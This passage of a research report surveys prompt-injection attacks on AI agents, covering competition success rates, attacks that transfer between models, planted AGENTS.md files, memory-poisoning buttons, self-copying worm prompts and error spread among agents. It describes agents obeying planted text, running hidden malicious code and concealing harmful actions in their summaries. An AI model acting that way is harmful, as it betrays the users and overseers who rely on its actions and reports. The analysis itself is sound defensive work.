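The paper also reports success rates of 5.7 per cent for direct attacks and 27.1 per cent for indirect ones. These percentages cannot be shares of all attempts, because the combined rate of 12.7 per cent in the same table is nearly twice the rate for the most vulnerable model. They are still evidence that indirect attacks were more successful, although the two kinds were also tested in different scenarios.

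The second competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, covered only attacks that used planted text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2 per cent) succeeded. The 41 scenarios included agents that used office and household tools, agents that wrote code and agents that operated a computer through its screen.

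In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent e-mails, and the attacker controls part of a marketing message in the inbox. The attacker tries to make the agent mark an e-mail about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. As in every scenario, participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause, but the agent took only one turn.

Success rates differed greatly between models:

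| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main competition and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. Gemini and Kimi had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, so general ability does not explain the gap in their resistance to attack. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more. Comparisons within this competition are fairly trustworthy, because participants did not know which model they were attacking and most models faced 130 to 160 people.

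Newer models resist prompt injection better, at least on other tests. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results in which attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Whether the user could notice

In 34 of the Arena's 41 scenarios, an attack also had to stay hidden to count, according to *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026). A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on whether it gave the attack away. In the other seven scenarios, only the action counted.

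Because of this requirement, the published rates are lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and its reply also met the criteria in about 53 per cent of those cases, which gives the 8.5 per cent in the table. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 23.7 per cent of harmful actions came with such a reply, so its published rate of 0.5 per cent implies harmful actions in about 2 per cent of attempts.

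In the other cases, the reply may have contained a clue. But some scenarios also required a false explanation, so an attack could fail the second test without being visible. A clue in the final reply may also come too late, since some actions are irreversible.

No real users took part, so the competition did not measure how often people notice an attack. Users might become suspicious for reasons the judging model missed, or overlook clues it caught. They can also read the logs of the agent's actions, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these too long and complex for most people to check effectively.

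### Attacks that work on several models

After the Arena, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The attacks worked 53 per cent of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, the most vulnerable model in this test, and 2.5 per cent of the time on Claude Opus 4.5. These rates are much higher than those in the competition because the test used only attacks that had already worked on at least one model.

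Attacks transferred very unevenly to models they were not designed for. The 44 attacks in the set that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded 0 per cent of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1 per cent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also notes this asymmetry.

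In the 2025 competition, related models from one company similarly shared many weaknesses. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about that competition, put the share of attacks that transfer at 15 to 50 per cent. However, Hofer and colleagues found that attacks generated by a computer search against two small open models did not work on GPT-5.

An attacker therefore gains most by finding an attack on a strong model, since it will probably also work on many weaker ones. This transfer increases *N* in the profit calculation, the number of deployments one attack can reach. Attacks on the weakest models are easier to find but reach fewer deployments.

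Some attacks also work in many situations with hardly any changes. In the Arena, one participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. In the 2025 competition, a template that required changing only the description of the harmful task worked in 58 per cent of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33 per cent on Llama 3.3 70B.

These transfer rates are somewhat uncertain. Participants could adapt a successful attack before trying it on another model, so some attacks were designed with several models in mind. Success also depends partly on chance. Attacks often failed even when rerun on the model they had originally broken.

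### Attacks during longer tasks

The Arena's agents had only one turn after reading the planted text. INFUSE, a benchmark Nguyen and colleagues published in October 2026, tests agents over whole tasks, such as fixing a program or setting up a server. It combines 40 tasks with 56 attacks, whose goals include stealing passwords, corrupting files and creating new administrator accounts. The researchers wrote the attacks in advance and planted them in files, file names, archives and program output. The agents worked in isolated containers, where they could run any shell command.

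Nguyen and colleagues recorded 41,824 runs under attack across 19 models. In the 26,220 runs without added defences, the attacks' average success rate was 19.6 per cent when a model judged the runs and 15.4 per cent when programs checked for specific traces of harm. Compared with human reviewers, the judging model tended to miss successful attacks, so the true rate may be higher.

Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 26.3 per cent of the time by the model's judgement, but GPT-5 still completed the user's task in 94.3 per cent of all its runs under attack. It often carried out planted instructions as if they were ordinary setup steps for the task. A user who checked only whether the program worked would usually have found nothing wrong.

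Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 3.2 per cent, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence of resistance. A spending limit cut off many of the model's runs, and the programs that checked for harm found it in 11.4 per cent.

The harness also seems to make a large difference to whether an attack works. The main tests used a simple harness with a single tool. Of 456 successful attacks repeated in Claude Code or Codex with the same models and tasks, only 102 (22 per cent) worked again. Some of that drop is probably unrelated to the harness, since successful attacks often fail when repeated. But success rates may well be higher in a test harness than in the products people use.

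### Why the percentages cannot be compared

At first sight, INFUSE's 19.6 per cent suggests that agents became about six times as vulnerable after the Arena's 3.2 per cent. But the three studies measured different things:

| | Agent Red Teaming | Arena | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the attacks | Participants, revising as they went | Participants, revising as they went | The researchers, in advance |
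| Where the text arrived | Chat or outside data | Outside data | Outside data |
| What counted as success | The agent broke a rule | The agent did harm and, in most scenarios, its reply concealed it | Planted text influenced what the agent did |
| What the rate is a share of | All attempts | All attempts | Prepared runs |
| Overall success rate | 3.4% | 3.2% | 19.6% |

The competitions counted every failed attempt, so a participant who failed 32 times before finding an attack that worked had a success rate of 3 per cent, even though they could then reuse that attack. The researchers wrote most INFUSE attacks in advance, so INFUSE's success rate is closer to what an attacker with a prepared text might achieve on a first try.

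Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn, because real attackers rarely see the conversation or know which tools an agent has. The competition also switched off the filters that some companies put around their models. But the rates are averages over all attempts, including beginners', and the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88 per cent of the activity. An expert with a proven attack could do much better than the average.

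Successful attacks are also hard to count. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. The Arena removed exact duplicates, but an attack resubmitted with one word changed counted as a new entry.

Even the ranking of models can change between tests. GPT models were among the most resistant in the Arena, but GPT-5 did worse than average in INFUSE. A company would learn more about its own risk by testing its own agent with the tools and permissions the agent will have in use.

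### Agents that check code for safety

Companies increasingly ask agents to check other people's code for security flaws. *Friendly Fire* (AI Now Institute, 2026) showed that such a check can itself let an attacker in. The researchers added a disguised harmful program to a copy of a real open-source library, and wrote documentation that made the program look like part of the project's normal security testing. Then they asked Claude Code and Codex to test the library's security.

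Both agents read the documentation, examined the program, judged it safe and ran it, which gave the researchers control of the machine. Claude Code was in its automatic mode and Codex in an equivalent one, so neither asked the user first. The researchers had designed the attack for Claude Code, but it worked unchanged on Codex. When they asked two of the models directly whether the code contained prompt injection, neither found any.

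This case resembles the altered README, because the documentation contained no overt command to do anything harmful. It described a routine check, and the user had asked the agent to run checks. In an earlier case, the maintainer of a testing tool had secretly added a direct command for agents to delete code. Claude Code detected and stopped it, though some other agents did not. Agents evidently recognise suspicious commands more easily than false descriptions of a program.

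The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed against other projects or with other wording. The risk is greatest for companies that have agents review every update to the libraries they use. If an attacker took over one of those libraries, each company's security check would start the attack, possibly before anyone had looked at the update.

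## How errors and injected instructions spread between agents

Companies often divide one job among several agents. For the invoice export, one agent might read the sales records and write a specification, another write the code, a third test it and a fourth report to the developer. If the first agent wrongly specifies that invoices carry the payment date, the coding agent will probably use that date, and the testing agent may check the code against the same specification. An instruction that an attacker planted in the sales records can pass from agent to agent in the same way.

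### A simple model of inherited errors

Suppose the agents form a chain in which each one reads the previous agent's message and writes its own. An agent that receives a correct message makes an error with probability *e*, and an agent that receives a wrong message corrects it with probability *c*. If *x*ₖ is the chance that the message is wrong after *k* agents, the chance after the next agent is

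*x*ₖ₊₁ = (1 − *c*)*x*ₖ + *e*(1 − *x*ₖ).

Here (1 − *c*)*x*ₖ represents inherited errors that survive and *e*(1 − *x*ₖ) represents new ones. In a long chain, the chance of an error settles where corrections cancel out new errors. At that point *cx* = *e*(1 − *x*), so *x* = *e*/(*e* + *c*). With *e* at 2 per cent, the model gives these shares of wrong messages:

| Inherited errors that each agent corrects | After 5 agents | After 20 agents | In a very long chain |
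|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 33% | 100% |
| 10% | 7.9% | 15% | 17% |
| 50% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Correcting a tenth of inherited errors, rather than none, lowers the share of wrong messages only slightly in a chain of five agents but by more than half in a chain of 20.

The model probably underestimates errors in long chains because it assumes that all errors are equally easy to correct. An error that three agents have missed is likely to be harder to spot than a new one, so *c* should fall as the message passes from agent to agent.

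### Where errors begin and how far they travel

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) drew up a taxonomy of failures in teams of agents that much of the later research uses. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, they closely analysed 150 traces (records of complete runs) and then labelled more than 1,600 from seven popular frameworks, which are ready-made software for running several agents together. They distinguish 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

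- **System design:** for example, an agent disobeys the task description, repeats a step or does not know when to stop.
- **Misalignment between agents:** an agent ignores what another has told it, or fails to ask for clarification.
- **Verification:** nobody checks the result, or the check is wrong.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied these categories to agents that estimate probabilities. In one case, the later agents in a chain settled on a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier agents had found any real evidence. In another, the agents criticised each other's answers, which can remove errors, but the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view.

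Agents that work for different people can fail in additional ways. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures with no equivalent in the older taxonomy, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has a capability it needs. Some familiar failures, such as misunderstandings about what the task covers, also become more serious.

These labels mostly describe symptoms, but to prevent a failure, a developer needs to know where it began. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for the origins of 95 failures in six multi-agent systems. For each run, they recorded the earliest mistake that led to the failure, the points where agents reused the wrong information, and any evidence that contradicted that information.

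The median mistake occurred 18 per cent of the way through a run, and agents reused the wrong information a median of five times before the failure became visible. The paper calls each reuse a hop, and one agent can account for several. Most often, a false belief went from one agent's plan or notes into a message to another agent, and then into an action. In ten runs, a managing agent handed its team a garbled or substituted task, and the team answered the wrong question.

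In 68 of the 95 runs (72 per cent), the trace contained evidence against the mistake before the failure. Agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. In 41, an agent had the evidence in its context but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but continued without acting on it. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

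In 29 runs, an agent or a tool detected a problem, but no response completely removed the wrong information. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the belief behind it, so the problem came back in another form. Going back to a saved state would have fixed the problem in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the mistake was in something like the plan or the task description, which the agents would have followed again.

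These results do not give the correction rate *c*, because the sample contains only failures. Most runs in which an agent used the contradicting evidence to fix the mistake would have succeeded and so been excluded. Agents in general may use such evidence much more often than seven times in 68.

Claude, a language model, also did all the labelling, and Wang and colleagues have no measure of how well it agrees with human annotators on these labels. They could compare its choice of origin with the decisive mistake marked by humans in 88 runs, and the two were within one step of each other in 59 per cent of them. The agents did not cause all of the failures. In 55 per cent of the 29 runs from one system, Magentic-One, the harness produced the final answer after the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent.

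### Which arrangements pass errors on

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Independent agents work separately, and the system combines their answers at the end. Decentralised agents discuss the task with each other. In a centralised team, a coordinating agent hands out the work and checks what comes back, and a hybrid team adds discussion between the workers. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, with the same tools and the same total number of tokens for each arrangement:

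| Arrangement | Success rate | Rounds of reasoning | Error amplification in traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

Kim, Gu and colleagues calculated the amplification factor of 17.2 from the tokens in the traces, not from final results, so it does not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often. Independent agents failed on 63.0 per cent of tasks and the single agent on 53.4 per cent, a ratio of about 1.2. Even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.9. The amplification factor did not significantly predict success by itself once the researchers had accounted for other features of the teams.

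*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a more general reason why 17.2 cannot be a ratio of failure rates. If each of *n* agents errs with probability *p*, the team fails with probability at most *np*, even if one error ruins the result. The ratio therefore cannot exceed the number of agents, which was at most four in the main comparison.

The comparison does suggest that checking within a team catches some errors. Single agents left out information that the task required at a rate of 15.8 to 25.2 per cent. The rate was 8.3 per cent in centralised teams and 11.2 per cent in decentralised ones, but 24.1 per cent among independent agents, who never saw each other's work. More elaborate teams also made errors of their own. Misunderstandings and conflicts between agents occurred at a rate of 12.4 per cent in hybrid teams and 1.8 per cent in centralised ones.

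Whether a team helps depends heavily on the task. In financial analysis, where agents could study revenue, costs and the market separately, a centralised team did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent. In a planning game where every step depended on the previous ones, all the teams did 39 to 70 per cent worse. The most robust result was that teams stopped helping once a single agent could do about 45 per cent of the tasks.

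The equal token budgets made the comparison fair but put teams at a disadvantage, because discussion left the agents fewer tokens for reasoning. Budgets averaged only 4,800 tokens per attempt. A company willing to pay for more tokens might get better results from a team, particularly on tasks that agents can divide up.

### How one false claim spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled how a single false claim spreads when agents exchange messages over several rounds. Let *sᵢ*(*t*) be the chance that agent *i* relies on the claim in round *t*. An agent drops the claim with probability *δ* and adopts it from each colleague who relies on it with probability *β*. The chance in the next round is

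*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*)*sᵢ*(*t*) + (1 − *sᵢ*(*t*))[1 − ∏(1 − *βsⱼ*(*t*))],

where the product covers every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. The main difference from the simple chain is that an agent may meet the same error several times in one round. If *β* is 0.37 and three colleagues rely on the claim, the chance of adopting it is 1 − 0.63³, or 75 per cent.

Xie and colleagues use this equation to derive a condition for early growth, *βρ* > *δ*, where *ρ* measures how densely the agents are connected. In a group of *n* agents that all read each other's messages, *ρ* is *n* − 1, so larger groups need a higher rate of correction to keep a false claim from spreading. The condition works less well for chains. If messages only go forwards, *ρ* is zero and the condition never predicts growth, although a false claim can still pass from each agent to the next. Xie and colleagues describe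 the condition as a heuristic, not a calibrated prediction.

They tested six frameworks by giving the first agent in each a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five of the six, every agent eventually relied on the notice, even in some teams with a reviewing agent. They also fitted the equation to four ways of connecting the agents and estimated *δ* at between 0 and 2.5 per cent per round, so the agents hardly ever dropped the claim after adopting it.

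A company should expect ordinary mistakes to be corrected much more often than this. The researchers put the notice in the first agent's own instructions, which agents are supposed to trust. An agent with no other information about the data's location cannot tell that such a notice is out of date.

In teams with a coordinator, the false claim reached every agent in both frameworks tested when it began with the coordinator. When it began with a worker, the infection rate was 15.9 per cent in CrewAI and 9.7 per cent in LangGraph. This is consistent with the results of Kim, Gu and colleagues. A coordinator can stop many of its workers' errors, but it also sends its own errors to everyone, so a company that can check only one agent should usually check the coordinator.

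Xie and colleagues also argue that errors get harder to reverse with time. Their evidence is that the agents had produced 1.0 rounds of contaminated work when a correction came at step 2 and 3.9 rounds when it came at step 6. This count measures how much work the agents would have to redo, not whether they would accept the correction, so it would rise with delay even if late corrections worked perfectly.

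An error at a single agent does much less harm in some other settings. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, inserted factual errors into six kinds of team that answered questions from Wikipedia articles. When every agent that read the shared input received the error, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points, because the other agents had the correct text and could often still reach the right answer.

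Xie and colleagues counted agents that relied on a false claim, whereas Yu and colleagues counted wrong final answers. Together, the two experiments suggest that an error spreads furthest when other agents have no independent access to the facts.

### Predicting the spread from single agents

Yu and colleagues also developed Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA), a method for predicting how far an error will spread. They run the same task twice, once with an inserted error, and a language model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. They use many such pairs of runs to estimate how strongly each agent responds to a change in its input.

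Suppose there is only one kind of error. If the testing agent passes on half of any change in its input and the reporting agent passes on 80 per cent, the path through both passes on 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent. If a second path to the final answer passes on another 30 per cent, REPA adds the two to get 70 per cent. The full method uses matrices instead of single numbers because one kind of error can lead to another, for example when a factual error makes the next agent invent an explanation. The matrix *W* describes how each agent's output affects the agents that read it, and the sum *I* + *W* + *W*² + … adds up the effects along paths of every length. Yu and colleagues treat every turn in a discussion as a separate step, so the paths never loop and the sum is finite.

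REPA was good at ranking situations by how strongly an error would affect the final output. The rank correlation between its predictions and the measurements (1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for no relationship) was 0.83 to 0.85 for the three Qwen models tested. A simpler method that ignored the individual agents averaged 0.47. REPA's correlation varied from 0.50 to 0.93 across ten sets of questions. REPA was only slightly better than the simpler method at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of about 0.23 compared with 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1.

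A developer could therefore use REPA to decide which agent to improve first, but not to estimate how often a system will fail. REPA predicts changes in content, and a changed answer may still be correct. In one test, the researchers disabled some of the agents' functions and then repaired only one agent. Repairing the agent REPA picked raised accuracy from 17 to 31 per cent, close to the intact system's 32 per cent. All these tests involved answering questions, so it is unclear how well REPA works for agents that use tools and change files.

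### Checking claims between agents

Xie and colleagues' remedy is a filter that checks messages between agents, so a company can add it without reorganising the agents. The filter splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has confirmed. It lets through claims that follow from the record and sends those that contradict it back to the agent that wrote them, with the evidence and a request to rewrite the message.

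Many claims neither follow from the record nor contradict it. In its fastest mode, the filter passes these on with a label saying that they are uncertain. The balanced mode looks for evidence on uncertain claims from the most influential agents, such as the coordinator, and the strict mode does so for all of them. The researchers tested each mode in three frameworks against false claims that they had inserted:

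| Protection | Final result free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Filter, fastest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Filter, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Filter, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |
| AGrail, which checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |

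The strict mode uses nearly three times as many tokens as the fastest mode but adds only five percentage points of protection, so the fastest mode is often the better choice. AGrail, an existing safeguard, kept the false claim out of most results, but the team could seldom finish its work when using it.

Detecting false claims was not enough to keep them out of the results. When the researchers switched off the part that blocks messages and sends them back, only 3.1 per cent of results were free of the false claim, about the same as with no protection (2.2 per cent). In the failures that Wang and colleagues examined, agents similarly noticed a problem but kept the wrong information.

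The filter did worse in some cases than the averages suggest. In LangGraph, the fastest mode kept out only 58 per cent of one type of disguised claim. The filter also checked uncertain claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built, and a company would need an equally reliable source for its own work. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the filter.

### How planted text reaches further agents

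A model may obey planted text for the reasons in the previous section. The text can then spread to other runs the same way errors do, through memory, shared files and messages.

A single injection can affect later sessions if the agent saves the planted instruction to memory and reads it again, possibly during unrelated tasks. The web page that contained the instruction may be gone by then, and the user may have no reason to connect the agent's odd behaviour with a page it read weeks earlier.

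A shared file can spread errors or injected instructions to agents that never saw the original source. Many coding agents automatically read an instruction file in the folder where they start, and several agents may use the same folder. Anyone who can change that file can influence all of them until somebody notices.

Messages between agents can hide where an instruction came from. Suppose a research agent summarises a web page and includes a planted instruction in its summary. A coding agent that receives the summary may be more likely to follow the instruction because it seems to come from another agent rather than an unknown website.

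Whether planted text keeps spreading depends on how many other agents each misled agent misleads. Suppose each misled agent's messages reach 20 others and the text works on 3 per cent of them. Each then misleads 0.6 others on average, and an outbreak that starts with one agent affects an average of 2.5 in total (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + …). If the text works on 10 per cent, each misleads two others, and the number of newly misled agents can double at every step until few are left to reach. Copies of one model tend to fail together, so text that works on only 3 per cent of all agents might work on nearly every copy of one model. It could then spread quickly within a company that uses only that model.

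### Laboratory demonstrations

*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) demonstrated a prompt that copies itself from agent to agent. The prompt made a model carry out a harmful task and repeat the prompt in its output. An e-mail assistant that read it would include it in an outgoing message, and the recipient's assistant could then do the same. The researchers named it Morris II after a worm (a program that copies itself between computers) that disrupted the early internet in 1988. They tested it only on assistants they had built, and the models they used are now long out of date.

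Agents can spread an attacker's text through their normal work, even if the text isn't designed to copy itself. Xie and colleagues sent false claims to teams of agents through ordinary messages, without access to the agents' hidden instructions. Claims inserted plainly rarely reached the final result, except in one case, where they did so in 46.7 per cent of tasks. Claims disguised to suit the agents' work had a success rate of 77 to 100 per cent in five frameworks and 32 to 52 per cent in CrewAI. LangGraph was among the most vulnerable frameworks even though it uses a coordinator, as CrewAI does, so a team's general arrangement does not reliably predict its security.

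NVIDIA demonstrated that injected instructions can reach an agent through shared files. In its test, a compromised code library checked whether Codex was running and, if so, created a file with instructions to add a five-minute delay to the developer's program and leave the change out of Codex's summary. OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack did not add significantly to the existing danger of compromised libraries.

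OpenAI has a point, because a malicious library that can write files can often do serious damage without an agent's help. But removing the library would not remove the instruction file or any changes the agent had already made to the program. Developers who find a compromised library therefore also need to check what their agents read and wrote while it was installed.

### Cases outside the laboratory

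Microsoft, Forever Security and Google have documented real cases of planted text or files that stay in place for a user or an agent to come across. None of the three describes such text then spreading from one agent to another.

Microsoft (2026) reported that companies had tried to alter the memories of AI assistants for advertising by hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking a button sent the user's assistant a prompt with an added instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and noted that free tools make the technique easy to use.

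If an assistant saves such an instruction, it can affect later conversations on other subjects, as Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* explains. A user who asked for an article summary could later get biased advice about health or money. Microsoft's figures cover only attempts, so they don't show how many assistants saved the instructions or changed their recommendations.

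In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a planted instruction file on a customer's computer. The company's software had stopped a coding agent from installing a package already known to be malicious. Somebody had started the agent in the Downloads folder, and it was following a file there named AGENTS.md. Codex reads files with this name when it starts and treats them as instructions for the job. The file on the customer's computer looked like ordinary engineering notes, and nobody knew how it had got there.

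Forever Security suggests that a website may have put the text file in the Downloads folder. Browsers can let a page save a file there without a click, and the page sets the file's name and contents. Operating systems block a downloaded program from running until the user approves it, but a text file needs no approval. An agent that starts in the folder may then follow the text as instructions.

The researchers tested this route in an isolated virtual machine. They had a web page save the attacker's original file, and Codex followed it and ran the malicious package. They also reproduced the attack on Claude Code. Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90 per cent of Forever's attempts, according to VPNLab's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026). The rate for Claude Code was about half, according to rulestack's post *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md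 into ~/Downloads*.

The file and the attempted installation are real, but the route from a website was demonstrated only in a laboratory and may or may not explain this case. Forever Security stopped the agent before the malicious code ran, and reports finding such a file on only one customer's machine. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, so the company's report is also advertising.

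Many users could still be exposed. Forever found that about half of its customers had run an agent in the Downloads folder, and about a quarter of agent sessions opened a real browser. Since September, Claude Code has read AGENTS.md when a folder has no instruction file specific to Claude Code, according to KIberblick, so one planted file can now affect both products.

A product could ignore instruction files in the Downloads folder, or ask the user before following one for the first time. Forever's argument that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to fix, because agents are supposed to obey these files, therefore seems too pessimistic. Users can avoid this route by starting agents only in folders that websites cannot write to.

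Attackers also plant files that do not depend on a model's judgement. Google Cloud describes a malicious settings file, found in a folder used by the AI coding editor Cursor, that Google's analysts linked to a known group of attackers. Code editors read such files when a user opens the project, and this one was designed to download code from the internet and run it without the user seeing. Security scanners failed to detect the file for several days. Training a model to ignore planted instructions would not stop this attack, because the editor reads the file before any agent starts work.

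## What attacks cost and how often they succeed

An attacker can write a sentence for agents to read, like the one in the PDF example, at almost no expense. But that alone doesn't make attacks on agents profitable. The argument that agents are cheap to exploit has four premises:

- Preparing an attack costs little.
- One attack works on many targets.
- Failed attempts cost almost nothing.
- A success is worth more than the attacker spends.

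If failed attempts cost almost nothing, an attacker can make up for a low success rate by trying again. How much retrying helps depends on why the earlier attempts failed.

### Success after repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *s*, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *s*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ. An attack that works 1 per cent of the time would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

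Measured rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The table compares the formula with three sets of results. The first three rows use figures Schneier quoted from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report a developer publishes with a model). The Opus 4.5 figures come from an earlier Gray Swan test, which The Decoder covered in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The news site VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures, from a test in which the model operated a computer through its screen.

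| Model | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

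Rounding does not explain the gap for Opus 5. The lowest single-attempt success rate that rounds to 0.2 per cent is 0.15 per cent, and even at that rate, the chance of at least one success in fifteen independent attempts would be 2.2 per cent.

The most likely explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. The published rates are averages over scenarios, and another attempt adds less in a scenario where an earlier one has probably succeeded. Any variation between scenarios therefore makes the average success rate after *k* attempts lower than the formula predicts from the average rate after one attempt. If attacks always succeeded in some scenarios and never in the rest, extra attempts would add nothing.

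The Opus 5 figures would arise if each attack attempt had a 6 per cent chance of success in one scenario out of 30 and no chance in the others. The average success rate would then be 0.2 per cent at one attempt and 2.0 per cent at fifteen. Many other mixtures would fit equally well, but in this one an attacker who knew the weak scenario would succeed at 30 times the published average rate for a single attempt.

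The results for Opus 4.6 are stronger evidence of such differences. The agent resisted all 200 attempts in about a fifth of the scenarios. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt would fail 200 times in a row only 13 per cent of the time. The success rate in most of those scenarios was therefore probably well below 1 per cent, although the average was 17.8 per cent. The test may have been small, since the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 attempts, 78.6 per cent, matches 11 out of 14.

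Attackers who learn from their failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. VentureBeat cites a test by the security firm Promptfoo in which jailbreak attempts on GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3 per cent of the time at first and 78.5 per cent in conversations of several turns. In a jailbreak, the attacker sees each answer and can build on it. Someone who plants text on a web page usually gets no reply, so this kind of learning is harder with indirect injection.

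### Success rates of recent models

Schneier's figures allow a comparison of nine models on one benchmark, which Gray Swan built from indirect attacks. Each percentage is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
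| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Sol is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. A company that saves money by having a less capable model process incoming e-mail may therefore be using its weakest model where attackers can most easily reach it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that 8.5 per cent of attacks on Astra succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's public competitions in early 2026, in which agents wrote code, used tools or operated a computer.

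Sol scored 20.0 per cent in Anthropic's test and 27.0 per cent in OpenAI's because the two companies used different sets of attacks. Astra's 8.5 per cent in OpenAI's test therefore can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0 per cent in Anthropic's. If the ratio between the two tests' scores were the same for every model, Astra would score about 6 per cent in Anthropic's test, close to Sonnet 5. OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards switched on but doesn't say whether Sol's were on, so some of Astra's improvement over Sol may come from the safeguards rather than the model.

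Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect attacks in OpenAI's internal test, up from 96.23 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trained Astra against the same kind of automated attacker it used in the test, so the test was probably easier than one with unfamiliar attacks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure for another model in the GPT-6 family. If the test was the same, attacks succeed almost 14 times as often against GPT-6 Sol as against Astra (2.87 per cent compared with 0.21 per cent).

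These tests predate the newest models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. The new models may well be more resistant, but a new release does not guarantee it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did hardly better than GPT-5.5.

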